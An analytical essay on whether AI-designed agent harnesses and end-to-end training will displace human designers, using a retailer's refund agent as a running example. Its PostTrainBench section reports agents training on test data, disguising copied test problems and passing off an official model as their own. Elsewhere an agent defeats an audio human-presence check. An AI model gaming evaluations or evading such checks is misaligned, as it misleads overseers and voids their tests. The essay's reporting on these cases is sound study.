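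Such a mismatch appears even when the harness helps the model. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. The model trained with a minimal harness and tested with a richer one scored 4.2 to 14.5 points lower than the model trained and tested with the richer one.

Prime Intellect draws a sweeping conclusion from this kind of dependence. *Prime Agent*, the company's August 2026 announcement of its own harness, calls joint learning of model and harness "the dominant paradigm" for new capabilities. The company concedes that nobody has yet trained a model around Prime Agent, and the harness's results without such training weaken the argument. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in Prime Agent, which the company says is higher than in the model's native harness. A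 capable model can evidently use an unfamiliar harness well, so the losses from mismatch in small models may not carry over to more capable ones. Chen and colleagues tested only models with four and eight billion parameters, which leaves that question open.

Joint training also ties a model to one way of working. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested five models on several sets of tasks, and for four of the models, the best harness varied between sets.

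The case for changing a model's weights is strongest when the model is the limit. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a "scaffolding ceiling" for small models. Once the harness provides the right tools and information, further edits to it can't supply reasoning ability that the model lacks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports one large gain from training the model as well as editing the harness. SIA, a system in which an AI agent chooses between the two, scored 70.1% on LawBench, the criminal-charges test, compared with 50.0% when it could edit only the harness.

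#### A model that does the harness's work

*HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) leaves the agent's main model unchanged and trains a second, much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to take over some of the harness's decisions. The small model decides which parts of the history the main model sees in full, which it compresses and which it drops. It also checks each proposed action and can reject it, for example when the agent is about to repeat a useless test. Its training is supervised, meaning that it learns to imitate good examples and receives no rewards.

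With Qwen3.5-35B as the main model, HarnessBridge solved 33.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks, against 31.5% for Meta-Harness and 30.3% for the human-designed Terminus 2. Its lead over Terminus 2 was only about three tasks, and Terminus 2 did better on SWE-bench Verified, with 61.6% against 60.2%. More impressively, HarnessBridge matched Terminus 2's score on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.4 while using about a tenth of the input text, even though it had learned only from software-repair tasks and from a different main model.

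So a learned harness can at least be cheaper to run than a handwritten one. But engineers still chose the small model's two jobs, the format of its decisions and the rule that it must cite evidence from the record before rejecting an action. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) removes more of the structure. It uses a harness to produce training examples, trains the model on them and deploys the model without the harness.

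### What a firm can afford and read

A harness is usually cheaper to change than a model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives this as the main reason to work on harnesses, and adds that most research groups can't afford to train a frontier model. A conference talk from AI Engineer (2026) points out that developers can improve the prompts or harness before they change the weights.

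If a trial conversation costs the retailer five cents, GEPA's average budget of 3,936 runs would cost about 200 dollars, and GRPO's 24,000 runs would cost 1,200. A large retailer could afford either. The environment may cost more, since every trial needs a simulated customer, a copy of the order system and a reliable score. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) notes that methods like GRPO become expensive when each attempt is a long session in its own software container, because they need several attempts at every task and have to wait for the slowest.

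The retailer may also be unable to train its base model, because it rents the model and vendors often don't let customers adjust the weights of their best models. It could train a small open model instead, but it would have to run that model itself and repeat the training whenever it switched to a newer one. Evolved prompts are easier to move between models. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by nine points, although harnesses don't always transfer this well. Training does have one lasting cost advantage, since a trained habit doesn't need a long prompt that adds to the bill for every conversation.

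The retailer's staff can also read a prompt. In the instructions GEPA evolved for HotpotQA, for instance, if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the next query should name the region. An engineer can judge whether that instruction is sensible, and delete or extend it.

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), the prompt GEPA evolved for Terminal-Bench grew from 5 lines to 195. It consisted mostly of lessons about particular tasks, and it made the agent worse on new ones. The researchers found the cause by reading the prompt. If training had put the same lessons into the weights, they would have seen the bad scores but could not have looked up the reason.

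Engineers can read a prompt without being able to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking prompts that lower performance. One prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to print the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer. Few engineers would have predicted that, so the retailer has to test a prompt as well as read it.

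### Who designs when the design is in the weights?

Someone still has to decide what the model practises. Prime Intellect divides a training environment into a set of tasks, a harness and a runtime, where the agent's actions take effect. The set of tasks includes the data, the tools and the scoring, so the retailer has to choose the complaints, decide which refunds count as correct and set what the agent may do to the order system.

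These choices cover the goal, the tests and the permissions. End-to-end training replaces much of the explicit design of the architecture and prompts. It also makes the tests more important, because training on a faulty reward builds faulty behavior into the agent's weights.

*Finding the Right Fit* describes a run in which an agent faced an audio challenge, apparently meant to check that a person was present. The agent installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio, passed the check and received full reward. A developer who trained on every successful run would teach the model to defeat such checks. Scoring this behavior as resourcefulness or as a violation is a design decision, which developers make even if they never think about it.

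### Can AI agents do the training?

AI systems could in principle take over that job too. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one high-end graphics chip. With no starter code, the agents had to find data, write the training code and submit a better model. The study covered four base models and seven benchmarks.

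| Model | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Base model, a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Best AI-trained version, by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The developers' official versions | 51.1% |

The third row is less impressive when compared with the second. Many base models fail only because they answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few examples fixes much of that without training. Most of Opus 4.6's lead over this method came from function calling, where a model must write a correct request to a tool. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored 75.9% there, against 1.7% for base models with examples. On school maths and programming, the trained models did worse than the base models with examples.

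The agents sometimes beat the experts on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling benchmark, while Google's official version scored 67%. But Google built its version for general use, while the agent trained its version for a single test. The study's AI judge also found that the same agent had trained three of the four base models on this benchmark's test data, so the 89% is reliable only if the judge caught every case.

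Cheating was common. The judge flagged Opus 4.6, the best performer, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, the agent copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official model as its own. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so only undetected cheating could raise the averages. A firm that let an AI agent train its refund model would need a similar check.

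The agents also seldom used reinforcement learning, the method that makes end-to-end training a candidate for the bitter lesson. All of them relied mainly on supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks. The limit of ten hours on one chip left little room for it.

Newer models do much better. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%. That closes about 79% of the gap, compared with 36% for the best agent in the original study, though the earlier figure covers all four base models. The model GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored higher than the official one on function calling (93.5% to 84.0%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with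 RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes further by building tasks to train the agents that do the post-training.

In PostTrainBench, people still chose the goal, test and rules and set up the judge. The agents took over the engineering within that framework, as meta-agents do for harnesses.

### What happens to premise 3

According to Premise 3, the winning method replaces human designers with AI. The evidence doesn't yet show which method will win, and the best results on small models come from combining end-to-end training with explicit design. But if end-to-end training wins, the premise is wrong about what replaces the human designer, because the workflow emerges from tasks and rewards without a human or an AI writing it.

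Authority over the agent's design then moves to whoever controls the training. A firm that trains an open model can keep that authority if its staff, rather than an AI agent, choose the tasks and rewards. A firm that rents a closed model has already given much of it to the developer. Even if the retailer banned meta-agents and wrote its whole harness by hand, the developer's training would still have shaped how its agent plans a reply, when it checks an order and when it gives up. The retailer would keep control of the 200-dollar refund limit, because that is in the harness.

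## Can people keep part of the design without losing performance?

A firm can fix some layers of an agent's design and let a meta-agent search the rest. The argument for unavoidable delegation treats agent design as a single job done either by people or by AI systems. If the retailer can split the work without losing much performance, premise 3 is too strong, because machine search could outperform human design without fully replacing the human designer.

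### Google's restricted search

The most direct test comes from Google. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compared a search that could rewrite a whole harness with one that had to change it piece by piece. The paper dates from 17 November, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Both searches started from 142 lines of Python in four modules:

- The context module builds the prompt and keeps the full history.
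- The control module reads the model's replies and stops the agent after 12 turns.
- The action module lets the agent run a command, view a file, edit a file or finish.
- The verification module should check the work before the agent stops, but at first it lets everything through.

The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and larger Gemini 4 models proposed the edits. The tasks were 60 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The restricted search used 12 of them to find faults and 8 for validation. The other 40 were held out, and half of those came from a software project the search had not used.

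The restricted search changed one module at a time. Its aim, slightly simplified, was to

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1

R is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it fails. C is the number of tokens it uses, and B is a limit of 110,000 tokens per task. G equals 1 only if the new harness h actually runs its changed code and does no worse than the starting harness h₀ on the validation tasks. The search went through the modules in this order:

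1. **Context.** The new version shortens any output more than two turns old and adds a status line. The search accepted it.
2. **Action.** The new version shows long files in sections and refuses to finish if the agent has changed nothing. The search accepted it.
3. **Control.** The new version raised the limit from 12 turns to 18. It did better on the 12 development tasks but worse on the validation tasks, and it broke the token limit, so the search rejected it.
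4. **Verification.** The new version blocks the agent from finishing until the edited files compile and a test run succeeds. The search accepted it.

The unrestricted search rewrote all four modules at once, with no validation and no token limit. A third search could only write rules into the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia then moved the finished harnesses to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, without further search.

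| Harness | Solved with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved with Gemini 4 Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 115,000 | 4 of 40 (10.0%) | 140,000 |
| Prompt rules only | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 61,000 | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 144,000 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 452,000 | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 285,000 |
| One module at a time | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 47,000 | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 65,000 |

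The gap between 40.0% and 42.5% is a single task, and telling a gap that small from chance would take roughly 3,000 tasks for each harness. The restricted design's lead on Argon is three tasks, which could also be luck. The difference in token use is much less likely to be luck. The unrestricted harness used nearly ten times as many tokens as the restricted one on the first model and more than four times as many on the second. One unrestricted run used over 2.8 million tokens, but without it the average would still be about 390,000.

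So the restrictions made the agent far cheaper to run without visibly lowering its success rate. But the study doesn't show which restriction was responsible. The restricted search used 100 trial runs, while the unrestricted search used 24 and made only one proposal, which it never validated. An unrestricted search with the same token limit and validation might also have found a cheap harness.

The starting harness was also very poor. Even Argon solved only 10% of the tasks with it, and the smaller model spent all 12 turns of most runs rereading large files. The rise from 5% to 40% therefore mostly comes from fixing obvious faults, and the study has no good human-made harness for comparison.

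The prompt-only search is also a form of partial delegation, in which people keep control of all the code. It did badly with the smaller model. Its first rule was never to finish without a tested change, yet the share of runs that finished without one doubled from 15% to 30% on the unfamiliar project. In the *VeRO* experiments, designers that could edit everything gained more than those limited to prompts and settings. A firm that lets AI write only the prompts may therefore gain little.

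### Why working on one part at a time can help

ModularRSI, which improves five parts of a harness separately, provides a cleaner comparison. Wu and colleagues ran it against two freer searches with the same training tasks and a matched budget. These are the results on Terminal-Bench, in per cent:

| Search | Average success | Solved at least once in three attempts | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
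| None | 47.6 | 58.4 | 30.3 |
| Whole harness at once | 46.4 | 64.0 | 24.7 |
| All five modules together | 44.2 | 61.8 | 24.7 |
| One module at a time, then merged | 52.4 | 65.2 | 36.0 |

Both freer searches left the agent worse on average than no search. The agent solved more tasks at least once but fewer reliably, probably because the searches had mixed useful changes with harmful ones.

Wu and colleagues designed the winning method, and their freer searches may have been weak baselines. Meta-Harness and AHE, which don't isolate modules in this way, reached 49.4% and 49.8% on the same budget. The restricted search beat AHE by 2.6 points, or a little over two of the 89 tasks.

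There are two likely reasons for the advantage. The first is that a restricted search has fewer candidates to test. If a harness has four modules and the meta-agent can generate ten versions of each, there are 40 module versions but 10,000 ways to combine them. A firm that can run 100 tests can try all 40 versions, but only 1% of the combinations.

The second is that separate changes are easier to judge. Suppose three edits would change the success rate by +3, +2 and −6 points, and their effects add up. If a search makes all three at once, the success rate falls by one point and the search discards them all. If it tests them separately, it keeps the first two and gains five points.

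Edits that work alone can fail together. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new output filter that cuts off the error message a new verification step needs. Two edits may also help only when combined, in which case a search that tests them one by one rejects both. Wu and colleagues finish with a merging round that looks for conflicts between modules, but it isn't designed to find good pairs among the edits the search has already rejected.

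### More freedom on a small budget

A restriction can make it easier to search for a good design, but it can also rule out the best ones. *ADIAS* tested this trade-off by giving every automated method ten rounds of 15 practice episodes. The table shows results for three of the five benchmarks and the average over all five. "Shop returns" is a set of customer-service tasks about returning goods, and TextCraft is a game in which the agent makes items from simpler ones.

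| Method | What it may change | Shop returns | ALFWorld | TextCraft | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade agent | Nothing | 75.0 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| SkillOpt | One text document | 12.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| AHE | Predefined components | 56.2 | 78.4 | 35.0 | 53.9 |
| Meta-Harness | All the agent's code | 43.8 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Hyperagents | All the code, including how the agent improves itself | 59.4 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 62.6 |
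| ADIAS | All the code, but at most three components per round | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 78.4 |

TextCraft supports the claim about a higher ceiling, because hyperagents scored more than twice as high as AHE on it. The paper's own example, ALFWorld, is a poor one, because AHE beat both of the freer methods there. Meta-Harness could change any code but scored below AHE on all five benchmarks, apparently because ten rounds were too few for it to benefit from that freedom.

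ADIAS leaves all the agent's code open to change but limits each revision to three components. It also keeps a list of the agent's recurring problems, the fixes it has tried and their results. A problem counts as solved only after it has not appeared in two evaluations in a row. When the researchers replaced this list with a plain archive of earlier agents, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 88.8 to 52.7. They report no test without the three-component limit, so its separate effect is unknown.

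Handling shop returns is the tested task closest to the retail agent's work. The handmade design beat four of the five automated methods on this task and lost to the fifth, ADIAS, by only two tasks out of 32. On a broader set of 115 retail tasks, with a larger search budget, ADIAS scored 81.7% and the handmade agent scored 68.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is about 4 to 22 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance. But the handmade agent was a standard reasoning loop with a memory, and a retailer's engineers would have tuned their agent for the job.

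### Dividing the work by task

A firm can also divide design by type of task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong AI models wrote harnesses for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, to use in answering questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each strong model received 195 labelled examples, and the final score came from 3,900 questions.

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% without a harness. With AI-written harnesses it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and the best run reached 91.2%. UserHarness, which people designed, reached 93.9%. The AI scores below appear to be the average of the best builder on each test, so the gap between UserHarness and the best single run is smaller than the gap in those scores.

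| Test | UserHarness | Best AI builder | Questions that AI-written harnesses answered by code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM (did someone notice a change?) | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 87% | 80% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA (goals and beliefs inferred from actions) | 98% | 84% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM (goals and beliefs of several people) | 96% | 88% | 36% |

The AI builders beat the human design on BigToM, where a few fixed rules give the answer, but the human design kept its lead on the tests that are hard to solve with such rules. The retailer handles both kinds of case. Fixed rules can settle whether a parcel came back within 30 days, but not whether a customer who reports an empty box is telling the truth. The retailer could let a meta-agent write the harness for the first kind of case and keep its engineers on the second.

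That division might not last, because the human lead almost vanished with a better base model. On Gemini-3.5-flash, UserHarness scored 94.1% and the best AI-written harness scored 93.9%. Extra structure also began to lower scores. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, Gemini did worse with the AI-written harness than with none, mostly on tests where it was already good. This never happened in the matching 20 combinations with GPT-5.4-mini.

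Qian and colleagues made every builder start from scratch. A firm with a good human design would give it to the meta-agent as a starting point, as the Meta-Harness researchers did on Terminal-Bench. The result might be better than both the human design and what the meta-agent would build from scratch.

### When human structure should start to hurt

By Sutton's reasoning, human knowledge helps most when computation is limited, as in a search with 100 trial runs, and its advantage should fade as computation grows.

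This can be made more precise. Let c_F be the best score possible in the free design space and c_R the best in the restricted one. c_F is at least as high, because the free space contains every restricted design. With a budget B, each search falls short of its best possible score by some gap, g_F(B) or g_R(B). The restriction pays as long as

g_F(B) − g_R(B) > c_F − c_R

The left side is the search difficulty that the restriction saves, and the right side is the value of the designs it rules out. More computation should shrink the left side, while the right side stays the same. Suppose the best possible scores are 70 and 60, and the gaps are 40/√B and 10/√B, where B = 1 is today's budget:

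| Budget | Restricted search | Free search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 |
| 9 | 57 | 57 |
| 100 | 59 | 66 |

With these invented numbers, the restriction raises the score by 20 points today and lowers it by 7 points once the budget has grown a hundredfold. If the restriction excludes no design better than those it allows, both searches have the same best score, and the free search never overtakes the restricted one. Convolution has lasted in computer vision for roughly that reason. The model also depends on the tests staying trustworthy, because a free search has more ways to exploit a bad test.

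Sutton's reasoning applies to restrictions that are guesses about what works, such as changing one module at a time. The 200-dollar refund limit is a decision about what the retailer wants, so more computation can't prove it wrong. It may still lower the score, because an agent that could refund any amount would probably close more tickets. None of these experiments measured that effect. Even in Google's unrestricted search, the agent worked in a closed environment and a separate program graded the results. Shah and Kathrotia recommend never letting a harness that can change itself control its own permissions, grading or audit logs.

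Researchers could look for the point where a free search overtakes a restricted one by testing both at 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 trial runs. Both would need the same starting harness, validation and token limit, which Google's comparison lacked. Each search would need several repeats, because AI-made designs vary so much between attempts, and about 750 held-out tasks to distinguish a five-point difference from chance. Repeating the experiment with an older and a newer meta-agent would show whether a better meta-agent lets the free search overtake after fewer trial runs.

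Wu and colleagues' restricted search kept improving as they raised the number of training tasks from 120 to 600. They report no results for free search at the larger sizes, so it could overtake restricted search just beyond 600 tasks or never.

The retailer can look for its own crossing point at less expense. Each time it runs the restricted search, it can run a free search with the same budget and compare the two designs on the following month's complaints. If the free search starts to produce the better design regularly, the retailer can drop the one-module rule and keep the refund limit.

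## Would a firm that keeps human designers be outcompeted?

Even if the technical premises hold and automated search regularly produces a better harness than a firm's engineers do, firms that keep human designers won't necessarily be displaced. Plenty of companies stay in business for decades with the second-best product in their market. Premise 4 is the further claim that the lead will be large and lasting enough to displace firms that keep human designers.

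A better design drives competitors out only if customers notice the improvement and it outweighs their other reasons for choosing a supplier, such as price, support and the trouble of switching. Competitors must also be unable to copy the design, or the leader must keep improving it faster than they can copy it.

Even expert buyers may not value a benchmark lead. Cursor sells a coding agent that runs on models from all the major AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's staff noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models, so they built their own tests.

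The size of the lead also depends on which harnesses are compared. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, claims from experience that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one. That may well be true, but a firm with competent engineers doesn't have a bad harness. In Evo-Bench, the human designs even narrowly outperformed the best machine-made one.

### A five-point lead, copied or renewed

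Suppose two vendors sell complaint-handling agents to online retailers. Vendor A lets a meta-agent design its agent's harness, while vendor B has engineers do it. The resolution rate of A's agent is five percentage points higher than that of B's.

If this is a single improvement that B's engineers copy in three months, A's five-point lead lasts only those three months and averages 1.25 points over the first year. The lead persists if a new base model comes out every three months and makes most of the old tuning useless. A retunes within days and regains its five points, while B's engineers take three months and finish just as the next model arrives. B is then almost always five points behind, even though its engineers eventually match every design.

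If *d* is the size of the lead, *L* the time B needs to catch up and *R* the time between model releases, the average lead is

d × min(L/R, 1)

The retailer handles 400,000 conversations a year, and a resolved complaint is still worth 2 dollars more to it than an unresolved one. A five-point lead is therefore worth 10 cents per conversation.

| Situation | Average lead in year 1 | Average lead afterwards | Value to the retailer over three years |
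|---|---|---|---|
| One gain, copied in three months | 1.25 points | 0 | $10,000 |
| Gain renewed every three months, B needs three months to catch up | 5 points | 5 points | $120,000 |
| Gain renewed every three months, B needs one month to catch up | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | $40,000 |

If switching vendors costs the retailer 60,000 dollars in integration, testing and staff training, the retailer leaves B only in the second case. Even then, B could keep the retailer by cutting its price by 5 cents per conversation. To win a new customer, who has no switching cost, B would have to charge 10 cents less than A. B goes out of business only if its profit margin is too small to allow these cuts.

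So how quickly B catches up matters as much as the size of the lead. If B let AI find the faults while engineers chose the fixes, it could cut its delay from three months to one, which would remove two thirds of its disadvantage.

### The case for displacement

New models arrive quickly. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, count 12 models in Epoch AI's capability index that were released in September 2026. Few vendors need to support all of them, but a vendor that offers its customers a choice of models has to retune often.

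Retuning by hand is slow. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, say that Cursor spends weeks adapting its harness to each new model. For example, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace text strings. Both companies' models can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and causes more mistakes. One model started to refuse work as its context filled up, and the team reduced the problem by changing the prompt.

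If retuning an agent for a new model takes three weeks and a vendor adopts a new model every four weeks, a rival that retunes almost instantly would be ahead three quarters of the time. Cursor does some of this work before a model launches, because model developers give it early access. A smaller vendor without early access would fall further behind.

Automated search could also make agents much cheaper, and customers notice prices more readily than benchmark scores. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (July 2026) tested this on seven routine business tasks. A meta-agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted the harness for three small models, and the researchers compared the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro itself in a standard harness. These are some of the held-out scores and costs per task for the best small model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters:

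| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard harness | Gemma 4, standard harness | Gemma 4, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving budget requests | 97.3%, $0.22 | 75.0%, $0.04 | 98.3%, $0.02 |
| Finding anomalies in sensor data | 98.9%, $1.45 | 5.0%, $0.06 | 99.4%, $0.03 |
| Managing a shopping website | 76.7%, $2.01 | 1.1%, $0.07 | 45.6%, $0.17 |
| Average of seven tasks | 89.7%, $1.74 | 31.4%, $0.04 | 80.2%, $0.07 |

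Across the three small models, adaptation significantly improved 16 of 21 combinations of model and task, and seven of them matched Gemini. On average, the adapted Gemma agent cost 4% as much to run as Gemini but succeeded 9.5 percentage points less often. The Gemma agent is the better choice if a success is worth less than about $17.50 more than a failure. For budget approval there is no trade-off, and a vendor that pays 22 cents per request would struggle to compete with one that pays 2 cents.

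The search itself is cheap. The paper reports that a $20 search pays for itself after 13 runs on average. But the researchers ran three searches for each combination and kept the best harness, so the total cost was $60, which would take about 39 runs to recover. Most businesses would reach that number quickly.

Adaptation also worked better on narrower tasks. In a controlled test, average accuracy was 89.1% when all the cases followed similar workflows and 68.0% when the workflows were most varied. This favors automation, because a vendor with 200 customers could run a separate search for each for about $12,000 in total, while few vendors could afford to have engineers tune 200 harnesses by hand and retune them for every new model.

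The paper doesn't compare its results with a harness adapted by hand, which weakens this evidence. In the budget task, the search gave the small model a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and a check that stops it from sending the same message twice. Engineers could have made the same changes, so vendor B could also move to a small model, only more slowly. People also had to supply the tasks and a way to score them automatically. Preparing those test cases for 200 customers could cost far more than the searches.

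The gains from using AI may also compound. Second Thoughts' *Hyperproductivity* (November 2025) describes small teams that use AI tools to improve their own AI tools, and so claim to become more productive every week. One programmer in China reports more than a million dollars of yearly profit from one or two dozen products, which he runs mostly alone. If such gains do compound, a firm that starts late could fall further and further behind. But the evidence is anecdotal and comes from enthusiasts. People also remain involved in these teams' work. One engineer put his own working habits into a 1,600-word instruction file, which is closer to handcrafting with AI's help than to handing over the design.

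### How long does a harness stay secret?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. According to the security company Trend Micro, thousands of GitHub repositories held copies within hours. Anthropic blamed human error and sent takedown notices.

Removing the copies didn't fully solve the problem, because someone soon rewrote the program in Python. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who claimed that the rewrite infringed no copyright. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* notes that nobody has tested this kind of AI-assisted rewriting in court. It adds that rebuilding a program without copying its code used to be expensive and take months, but an AI agent can now do it overnight.

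Leaks like this are rare, but competitors can also learn from what firms publish deliberately. OpenAI open-sources parts of its harness. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* interprets this as a bet that the advantage lies in the model, the pace of development and distribution. Heule and Katz say other coding agents have adopted many of Cursor's published techniques for letting a model fetch its own context.

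Claude Code doesn't seem to have collapsed after the leak. Malo and colleagues searched GitHub for code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026 and found 16.46 million, 87% of them credited to Claude Code. This figure overstates Claude Code's market share if its users credit their tool more often than users of other tools do. Still, such a large share would be unlikely if the harness code had been the main thing keeping competitors away.

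This helps firms with human designers in two ways. First, if a leading harness can become public without obvious damage to its owner, a somewhat better harness probably isn't enough to ruin the owner's competitors. Second, engineers can copy ideas from machine-made harnesses. Vendor B could read a published one, adopt its check for repeated messages and reject the rest, without running a search of its own.

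A product that keeps changing is harder to copy, because a copy of the leaked code goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. Some vendors also have advantages that aren't in the code. Cursor tests different versions of its harness on real users and measures how much of the agent's code they keep. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the company also took the open model Kimi 2.5 and trained it further in a simulated version of its harness. A competitor that had the harness but not the resulting model would get only part of the benefit.

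### From better technology to sales

Technical gains can also shrink before they reach customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI coding tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, developers recorded 180% more code changes, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%.

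The comparison with releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate the effect on releases of the newest tools, which work alone and can't release software directly. Excluding those tools, the increase in code changes is 140%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to stages that people still handle, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows the consequence. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage and Y the finished output. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, then

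Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising X by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by only 24%. Even infinite code would increase output by no more than 26%, because human effort stays the same.

For agent design, this means that better harness code may do little for a vendor whose sales depend on slow integration work or security reviews. But the same result also implies that if human review is the bottleneck, a rival that removes the reviewers could gain much more than one that only speeds up the design. Firms that want to keep people in charge would then face pressure to give up human approval, at least where mistakes do little harm.

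More software doesn't guarantee more customers either. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. A growing share of them attracted almost no users. However, the study excludes enterprise and internal software, which includes the retailer's agent.

The best recent evidence on larger organisations is *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller firms, the share stayed at 22%. Yet the share of all respondents who saw any effect of AI on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax remained at 37%.

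Profits may be flat because agents don't yet give firms much of an advantage, but strong competition would produce the same result. If every retailer cuts its costs with agents and passes the savings on to customers, no retailer earns more, but one without agents would still lose money. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't cover who designs the agents, so it offers no direct evidence on premise 4.

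About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their firm's earnings to AI and called its value significant. Their firms were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business, and were also more likely to have rules for when a person must check a model's output. These are self-reported correlations from 92 people, so they don't show that either practice caused their success, but they suggest that firms can use agents heavily and still keep human checks.

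### What buyers pay for

Malo and colleagues looked for signs that customers are replacing purchased software with tools they build themselves using AI. The technical ability to do so has grown quickly. In one extreme case, a group of developers created 12 applications to rival products such as Photoshop and Excel in 12 days, with AI credited in at least 61% of the changes. But according to the project's own plans, the typical application was only 50% ready for real work.

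Spending has changed much less. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that firms build for themselves fell slightly. The in-house figure could miss some of the change because it values software by what firms pay their developers. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Nobody has verified how much spending those decisions displaced, or whether the in-house tools work well.

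One explanation is that customers buy more than the code. Malo and colleagues count checking, migration, maintenance and the expected cost of failures as part of the cost of building your own software. They also cite the economist David Teece's argument that assets such as distribution and service can protect a firm even when its product becomes easy to imitate.

The same reasoning applies to agents. A retailer may prefer a vendor that resolves slightly fewer complaints but explains its mistakes, connects to the existing order system and accepts liability for wrong refunds. Human-designed agents could also be more reliable, since automated searches often produce agents that fail at tasks earlier versions could do. But Malo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't show how much such support and liability terms help a vendor maintain its prices or get its contracts renewed. A vendor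 with machine-designed agents could offer the same support and accept the same liability.

### Has any firm been displaced?

Nobody appears to have documented a firm losing its business because people designed its agents, or winning business because AI designed them. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because customers rarely know who designed an agent's harness, and a vendor that loses a contract can blame the price, the model or its sales staff.

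The leading products also mix human and machine design. Heule and Katz describe work on Cursor's harness as mostly driven by a vision of what the agent should be, which its staff then test and refine. But AI does much of the repair work. Every week an automated agent searches the logs for new faults and files reports, and other agents start on the fixes. In one focused effort, this process helped cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of ten. Claude Code is a similar mixture. We therefore can't learn from competition between these products how a purely human-designed agent would do.

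Researchers could get better evidence by comparing vendors in the weeks after a major model release. If premise 4 is right, vendors with automated retuning should gain customers during those weeks, and slower vendors should fail to win them back later.

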